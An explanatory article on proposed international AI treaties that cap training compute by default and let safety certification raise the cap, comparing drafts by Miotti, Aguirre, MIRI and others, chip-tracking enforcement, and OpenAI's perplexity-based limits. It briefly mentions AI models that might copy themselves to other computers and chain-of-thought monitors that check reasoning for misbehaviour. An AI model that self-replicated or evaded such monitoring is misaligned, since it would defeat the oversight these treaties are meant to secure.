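# AI treaties with a default capability ceiling that safety certification can raise

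## What does it mean to cap AI by default and unlock more by certification?

A default capability ceiling with safety certification is a design for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Member states would forbid building AI systems above a set level of computing power or capability. A developer could exceed that level only by passing an agreed safety review, and the states would raise the level as methods for checking safety improved. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026. Researchers and campaigners have proposed the design, and parts of it appear in national laws and AI companies' internal rules.

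The simplest real example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology, began collecting signatures for it in October 2025. The institute's press notice, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for the prohibition to stay until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

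News reports such as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described this as a call for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are partly right, because under this design development is unlawful at first but evidence can make it lawful.

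A treaty would have to specify who decides that a scientific consensus exists and how to measure public buy-in, which the petition leaves open. The prohibition would also be hard to verify, because an inspector who visits a data centre before a training run cannot observe whether the resulting system will outperform all humans. Most people who have drafted treaty texts have therefore looked for something that an inspector can count.

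### Why a treaty might limit computing power

They usually choose training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to build a model. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Companies seldom publish the total, but it is simple to estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, an imaginary run might use 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 (a one followed by 15 zeros) operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at the precision common in training. If the chips average a third of their top speed for 90 days, the run uses about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and an executive order that Joe Biden signed in 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26.

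Using a finished model also takes computing power. Engineers measure this running compute as a rate, in FLOP per second, because it continues for as long as people use the model.

Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of general data and acquires its basic abilities. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves and often extend what it can do, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Pretraining is a large, planned event that a company can postpone. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next flagship model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research runs continued. Such flagship models are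 called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one today.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them regulate models by training compute. Compute is an attractive measure because it can be estimated before training from the number of chips a developer will use, their speed and how long they will run. The chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments have a chance to find and withhold them. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws.

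There is no comparable number for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in 2024 that its evaluations could not "act as a 'certification' function", meaning that they could not give confident assurance that a particular system was safe. A distinction in Hubinger's (2023) *RSPs are pauses done right* helps explain why. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something, such as copy itself to other computers, if it tried, while a safety evaluation tests whether it would try. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thought that developers could already do capability evaluations reliably, given careful engineering, but that nobody yet knew how to do robust safety evaluations. A safety certificate for a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe depends on a robust safety evaluation, unless the reviewers can satisfy themselves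 that outside safeguards would contain the system whatever it tried to do.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Scaling laws are observed patterns that may not hold, so some researchers want thresholds that combine several measures, such as the amount and quality of the training data. Experts also disagree about whether to count only pretraining compute or to include the compute used for post-training and for running the model. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues draw on, treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models worth a closer look. A default ceiling relies on the threshold much more heavily, because a developer may not build even a harmless model above it without a certificate, whereas a filter would only require some paperwork.

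### The parts of the design

Whoever drafts such a treaty has to fill in five blanks.

- The quantity limited. Training compute is the usual choice. Some proposals add the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the capabilities that developers expect a model to have.
- The default ceiling, which is the level above which development is unlawful unless the developer has permission. The figures in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, mostly below the thresholds in national law. A treaty may have several ceilings, and the band between two of them is a tier with its own safety requirements.
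- The safety review, meaning the examination that a system or a training run must pass to go above a ceiling, with the evidence it calls for and the standard of proof.
- The body that decides. It might be an international agency, a network of national institutes or the member states voting together. Its decision that a given system may exceed a given ceiling, under stated conditions, is a certificate.
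- The rule for revising the ceilings: who may move them, how often, and on what grounds.

Suppose a treaty sets its ceiling at 10^26 FLOP and a company plans the run of 2.6 × 10^26 described above. The company files its plan, and the deciding body sees from the number of chips and the length of the run that the total will exceed the ceiling. The company must then apply for a certificate. It has no finished system to show, so the reviewers would have to work from its earlier models, its security arrangements and its plans for testing the new model during training. If they are satisfied, the certificate might allow this one run up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while the ceiling for every other developer stays at 10^26. The certificate might also forbid the company to release the model until a further examination.

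A certificate lets one system exceed the ceiling, while raising the ceiling lets everyone build up to the new level without asking for approval. The states might raise it once reviewers had examined enough systems of a certain size, using methods they trusted, that they no longer needed to examine each one.

Ceilings in FLOP may also have to come down, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If they learn to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the run in the example would need only 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and would fall under the ceiling with no review. The states would have to lower the ceiling tenfold to keep the same systems above it. If safety methods were also improving, a treaty could lower its ceiling every year and still permit more capable systems each time.

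Certification is one kind of exception to a ceiling, and a treaty could allow others. Several proposals would let a joint international laboratory work at capability levels forbidden to everyone else, and a treaty could also grant research permits.

### How it differs from a ban, a pause and a licence

A permanent ban includes no safety review, so even if researchers found a reliable way to show that a system was safe, the ban would stand until governments repealed it. Some drafts combine a permanent ban with a cap that certification can raise. Scholefield and colleagues describe one treaty proposal with a top level that nobody may cross, and another in which the prohibition on the riskiest systems lasts only "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

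A pause with an end date expires on that date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. A default ceiling stays in place until certification raises it, even if safety research stalls for twenty years. Real pauses often combine a date with a condition. Anthropic's six-week delay has a target date in January 2027, but Amodei said the company would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory.

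Many countries license new medicines without a ceiling. The regulator examines each product on its merits, and no size or strength is ruled out as a class. Under a default ceiling, developers need no certificate for systems below it, but the whole class of systems above it is prohibited until certification raises the ceiling. The lack of an agreed way to judge those systems is enough reason to keep them prohibited, whereas an ordinary licensing authority has to find some way to decide on a product it cannot judge.

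These boundaries depend on how hard the review is. A default ceiling is effectively a more complicated licensing system if nearly every applicant passes, and a ban if nobody can. In 2023, Hubinger argued that the best way to get a full stop was to write conditions for continuing that were essentially impossible to meet.

### Origins

The idea took shape in 2023, during a debate over how to halt AI development and for how long. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. The letter thus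 contained a rough ceiling and a safety standard, but did not make meeting the standard a formal condition for resuming. The laboratories ignored it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that making such systems safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for militaries, and a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the years as algorithms improved. He would have liked to make an exception for AI built only for biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

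A third line of thought came from inside the industry. That September METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) named a type of company rule that states what level of capability a developer can handle with its current safeguards, and when it must stop until the safeguards improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called these policies a first step and expected voluntary commitments to fall short. Hubinger, who had helped to draft Anthropic's policy, argued the next month that anyone who wants a pause must have in mind some condition for ending it, and should write that condition into the policy. Read this way, a scaling policy is a conditional pause and very close to the treaty design, except that the company sets its own ceiling and judges its own compliance. In 2025 a commenter on his post wrote that voluntary policies were not pauses done right, but that policies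 governments imposed through international regulation might roughly be.

Governments have not taken that step. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on compute or capability. In November 2026 Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. On the same trip, he and China's president Xi Jinping agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though no written statement from the talks records this. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode recorded after that month's US elections, Wiblin treats an AI treaty with China as something Washington might one day want to pursue.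 Smaller states may move sooner. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urge countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require safety tests and independent audits for access to their markets, and to bring an agreed set of limits on frontier development to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

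## How would a ceiling on computing power work, and what would lift it?

Most drafts of a compute-based treaty set two thresholds for training runs. Authorities would register, monitor or license runs above the lower threshold and forbid runs above the higher one, the ceiling. The main drafts since 2023 put the ceiling anywhere from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They cover how to detect forbidden runs in much more detail than how to permit one. None sets out a full procedure for a company to get a general-purpose model certified above the ceiling, and the most detailed safety reviews apply to systems below it.

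### The drafts of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the first complete treaty texts. Other researchers usually credit the text to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil together. Member states would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. A "Danger Threshold" is a thousand times lower, at 10^21 FLOP. This is the lowest figure in the range that Scholefield and colleagues reported, so that range includes thresholds for monitoring as well as for bans. Between the two thresholds, a developer would have to show that it followed appropriate safeguards. Miotti's examples include information security, estimates of the probability of accidents, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Each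 state would write its own rules, and the treaty sets no minimum standard for passing.

An international agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. That is a very high bar for lifting a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because the evidence must cover systems far beyond a model of that size. The agency could also adjust the threshold, though Miotti expected it to lower it as training methods improved. He gave no standard for a modest increase, such as from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP based on tests of models in between.

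Two gaps would make the ceiling even harder to lift. The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, because states promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith. A separate clause also prohibits superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, however much compute they need, so lifting the compute threshold would leave that ban in place. The preamble suggests that Miotti meant both prohibitions to be conditional, since it describes such systems as acceptable once the international community is confident it can control them.

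*Taking Control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil's companion policy paper, adds an exception for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which could develop models above 10^24 FLOP while everyone else stayed below. Under the treaty text, the agency would research very powerful systems, but no provision expressly exempts it from the ceiling.

Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (2023) has a similar but limited exception. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 2023 proposal, posted on an online forum, set "Frontier" and "Horizon" thresholds and forbade development above the Horizon threshold by default.

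In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that firms should need a licence to train a model above a threshold, for which they suggested 10^24 FLOP. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to serve firms without a licence. An international organisation would certify states whose regulation met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Certification would show trading partners that a country regulates AI properly, but it would not permit any particular system.

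### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher ceiling in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. In its appendixes, he gives an example of how governments might close the "gates" to AGI by limiting training to 10^27 FLOP and the running of a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The limit on speed matters because developers can often get better results from a finished model if they use more computation on each answer.

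Aguirre's scheme would start with the US president asking every company that is based or does business in the United States, or uses American-made chips, to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The government would press other countries to do the same and might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and its member states would agree on legally binding limits.

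The agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. It could also raise the limit if it judged this safe and advisable. Aguirre suggests "provable safety guarantees" as the sort of evidence it should look for.

Below the ceiling he sorts systems by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without much human oversight. Generality is the ability to do many things the developer did not specifically train for. Intelligence, in his sense, means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence but not generality. The number of strong properties determines the tier:

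- RT-0 systems are weak in all three properties and face no requirements.
- RT-1 systems are strong in one. Developers may train them freely, but releasing them may require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), depending on the risk.
- RT-2 systems are strong in two. The developer registers the training run with its national authority. Before release it needs an approved safety case, which shows that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, and independent audits.
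- RT-3 systems are strong in all three, which is Aguirre's definition of AGI. The national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. To release the system, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and meet specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, alignment with human values, resistance to misuse and a kill switch that nobody can remove.
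- RT-4 covers any model over 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP per second of running speed. Both training and release are "prohibited pending international agreed lift of compute cap".

Of these drafts, RT-3 comes closest to a worked-out safety review for powerful general-purpose systems. It lists what a developer must demonstrate, but not how to measure alignment with human values. Under RT-4, a developer must wait until governments raise the ceiling for everyone, however strong its evidence.

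Aguirre also proposes liability law as a milder incentive. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without negligence. A developer would face only ordinary liability if an agency or an accredited auditor approved its safety case, or if it stayed under a compute threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

### The MIRI agreement

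Among proposals with a full treaty text, those from Miotti and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, set the lowest ceilings. MIRI's version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and, at first, be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, subject to their veto.

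The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. They chose 10^24 because they expect models of that size to be safe with current algorithms, and because a low limit leaves some margin if algorithms improve. The best models already took more than 10^24 FLOP to train when they wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24.

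A treaty that sets its ceiling below the state of the art must also deal with existing models that exceed it. By the drafters' count, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running models they have already downloaded, but they may be able to stop people from improving them substantially. The draft therefore bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP and counts all further training of older models as post-training. Miotti's treaty prohibits possession and use as well as development and makes no exception for existing models, so as written it would outlaw all of them.

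MIRI's draft requires the most detailed review for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before such a run starts, the government concerned must give the Technical Body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either country may refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

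The draft gives much less detail about what happens above 10^24 FLOP. The Technical Body may authorise "carveouts" for work such as medical technology, driverless cars and tests of AI safety, and for anything else that its head, the Director-General, judges safe. Some of these could exceed the ceiling under the body's oversight, unless the United States or China vetoed them. The draft does not specify what evidence an applicant must supply or what counts as safe. Its examples are mostly narrow applications, so the carveouts seem intended for useful specialised systems, and it is not obvious that a better chatbot would qualify.

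The drafters expect the ban to last for decades if necessary, and the agreement has no expiry date. Their summary of how the agreement would work lists conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions:

- researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of solving problems over several years;
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
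- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions for lifting the ceiling that concern unemployment or the concentration of power. The articles include no such conditions, and the drafters describe the details as open to debate. The articles let the Technical Body change the FLOP thresholds, subject to vetoes by the United States and China, and set no standard of evidence for raising them. If both governments wanted a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, they would not have to wait for scientists to agree about alignment. The ban on superintelligence is in a separate article, and ending it would take a formal amendment by the Executive Council.

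### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposed AI treaties and then proposed their own, which does not specify a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. They could add other measures if compute alone proved a poor guide. The treaty would cover civilian and military models in the public and private sectors, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

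A developer above the threshold would undergo three kinds of audit. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during its development, at intervals they had approved, with enough access to examine its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security, and could separately check its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The institutes might also ask for a safety case showing that risks stay below a stated number. The proposed precedent is the US nuclear regulator's target that a reactor's chance of core damage should stay below one in 10,000 per year. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused.

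This review applies above the treaty's main threshold, unlike Aguirre's and MIRI's, and it specifies who does the checking. The threshold is also weaker than theirs, because crossing it triggers regulation but does not by itself make the run unlawful. The proposal rejects an exempt international laboratory, so the same audits would apply to everyone.

PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed something similar with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Whether a developer could continue would depend on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The group also wants the threshold to cover models that developers expect to outperform GPT-4, but concedes that performance is difficult to predict and that this part may be hard to enforce.

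### What counts towards the total

Two treaties with the same ceiling could treat the same model differently, because the drafts count FLOP in different ways. AI developers often save time by using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than 32-bit ones. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the others, so a developer could argue that most of its training does not count. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

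A developer can also train one model on another's output through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a large model's answers. The smaller model gains abilities that its own training compute would not suggest. Aguirre's accounting in Keep the Future Human therefore also counts the compute used to produce the training inputs. A small model that took 10^24 FLOP to train on the output of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model would count as at least 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute behind an input is left out only if a person has significantly changed that input.

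Aguirre leaves out trial models that people train and then discard, which may be a large loophole if a company learns a lot from them. MIRI's definition of a training run is broader here and explicitly includes large-scale searches for the best training settings.

### The thresholds side by side

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify compute thresholds, while the other four deal mainly with verification. The four with thresholds are Aguirre's scheme, the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

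| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Post-training forbidden above (FLOP) | Running speed forbidden above (FLOP per second) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Computing speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^23 | – | 10^22 | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | – | 10^19 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
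| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | – | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

The comparison's reference list shows that the proposal it labels "Miotti" is the later plan, *A Narrow Path*, and not the 2023 treaty. *A Narrow Path* has a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's 10^24. It would also require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute the modification takes.

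The two ceilings have different aims. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would nearly freeze the development of new general-purpose models while leaving older ones in use. Under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a developer could still carry out the hypothetical 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP run described earlier, subject to registration and any approval its tier required. The question of what evidence should lift the ceiling would therefore arise almost immediately under MIRI's agreement and later under Aguirre's.

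### How inspectors would enforce a ceiling

The height of the ceiling also determines how many computers inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, the chips would pass Miotti's Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP in less than a day. The MIRI draft therefore requires states to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Aguirre's closest supervision starts at 10^18 FLOP per second, which is roughly a thousand H100s, or about sixty times the MIRI threshold. Clusters that large would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

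Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent misuse of the chips they already monitor, track new chips from the factory, and find existing chips that someone has hidden. The authors think monitoring known chips can work even under a low ceiling, because inspectors can shut down a facility as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their circuits.

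Hidden chips are the weak point of a ceiling on computing power. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A facility with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. Researchers can trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further searching. They note that their 10,000-chip threshold for detection rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that a government trying hard to hide a facility might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

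Combining that figure with MIRI's assumptions about chip speed implies that a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, but would need about three years for 10^27. MIRI's lower ceiling is therefore enforceable only if inspectors find nearly all the small clusters too. The draft gives states 120 days to do this, but according to its appendix, the smallest clusters may take up to two years.

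### One training run under each set of rules

Suppose a company plans to train a new general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about five weeks. This is roughly six times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. The table shows the outcome under each set of rules and how far each has developed a safety review for systems above its main threshold.

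| Rules | Outcome for the run | Safety review above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Forbidden, at 30 times the ceiling | None for a single system |
| *Taking Control* | Lawful only inside MAGIC | Mentioned: developers should provide evidence of safety |
| Bilge's treaty | Forbidden even to the joint laboratory | None above the top level |
| Trager and colleagues | Needs a licence | Mentioned, as a condition of the licence |
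| PauseAI | Depends on tests for dangerous capabilities | Mentioned |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | Lawful after registration, and perhaps prior approval | None above 10^27 FLOP, but worked out below it |
| Scher and colleagues | Forbidden, at 30 times the ceiling | Mentioned for carveouts, but worked out below 10^24 FLOP |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, if the threshold is below the planned total | Outlined in some detail |

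The run would also be three times over Al Ramiah and colleagues' ceiling, and would need a licence under *A Narrow Path*.

Under Bilge's treaty, the company's run is only a fifth over the top level. If the company cut it to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the joint laboratory could lawfully carry it out, but the company still could not.

Under Aguirre's scheme, the company registers the training run because it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If the company expects the model to be general and as good as human experts but unable to work for long without supervision, the model is RT-2 and training can begin. If the company expects it to be able to work on its own as well, the model is RT-3 and the authority must approve the safety plan first. The company has to make this prediction before training, and it has an incentive to predict the lower tier.

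Under MIRI's rules, if a company goes ahead anyway, its government must stop the run and report it. The agreement presumes that unauthorised training over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the company could not defend itself by pointing out that its model is ordinary. Other states could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or a military strike on the data centre. The company would not be allowed to spend the same 3 × 10^25 FLOP on improving an older model either, because that is 300 times the post-training limit.

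The result under the conditional treaty depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the safety institutes set the threshold at the European Union's 10^25 FLOP, the training run falls within the treaty and auditors examine the model as it develops. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which suggests that the company must show that the risk is acceptable. They then write that states would pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the burden of proof is on the institutes. Both readings give the same result when the evidence is clear, but if the auditors finish their tests and still cannot tell whether the model is dangerous, the company must stop under the first reading and may continue under the second.

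## Can the ceiling be set on capability instead of computing power?

A treaty could forbid models above a certain level of capability, whatever computing power a developer used to build them. That would be closer to what governments worry about, but it is hard to find a measure of capability that inspectors can check and that still works after the next change in training methods. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits based on capability, but none gave a figure for the first limit. OpenAI proposed an industry standard and Anthropic an American law, so treaty drafters would have to adapt their ideas.

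### What a ceiling on compute misses

Developers can make a model more capable without a larger pretraining run. For instance, they can do more post-training, or train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain-of-thought reasoning) and then let it reason for longer on hard questions. This extra computation takes place after pretraining, and much of it happens only when someone uses the model.

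OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found. Until GPT-5, each main GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* One reason OpenAI used less was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A ceiling on pretraining compute set between the amounts used for the two models would have forbidden GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, and allowed GPT-5, which was better.

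Some treaty drafts deal with part of this problem. The MIRI agreement has a separate limit on post-training, and Aguirre would limit how fast a developer can run a finished model. Better algorithms would still weaken both limits over time. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

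Thresholds in FLOP also go out of date as companies build bigger models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, includes a complaint about sample legislation that the company circulated in Congress. The draft defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP, the figure the European Union had chosen three years earlier, although training the newest models takes about 10^27. California and New York use 10^26 in their laws. If these figures are right, a definition meant for the most advanced models would now cover models trained with a hundredth of the compute used for the newest ones.

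### How perplexity works

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a fragment of computer code. To measure perplexity, researchers run the model on text that was not in its training data and note the probability it gave to each token that came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, remove the minus sign and average the results. This average is called the cross-entropy loss or the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

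For example, suppose a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.03. The perplexity is about 2.8, which is equivalent to an average uncertainty of 2.8 equally likely options per token. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.72 and a perplexity of about 2.1. Most of the improvement comes from the third token, which the first model had rated very unlikely.

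OpenAI's published scores come from a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. The table's third column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
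| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| The next window | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences compound over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 does.

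### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's case for perplexity depends on his view that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later techniques such as post-training mostly draw out what is already there. He also thinks perplexity will stay useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. Models had largely mastered the tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by the time of GPT-4, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout.

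He is also worried about AI systems that do AI research. He writes that "as soon as 2027" there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He compares this to mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and after it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another. If something similar happens in AI research, models could improve quickly with no increase in compute. Their perplexity would still fall, whether people or machines found the new methods.

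He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. An industry standard would set the first limit and what developers must achieve before crossing it, and further limits would follow, as in a treaty with several ceilings. A lower score means a more capable model, so the ceiling would be a minimum score, such as "no model below 0.70".

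PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the idea.

Pachocki's figures could still be used to set a limit. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit of 0.70 would stop developers at the edge of that range as a precaution, because nobody knows how to calculate which score is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's graph.

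Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure himself, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes in full:

- Companies test on different data and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
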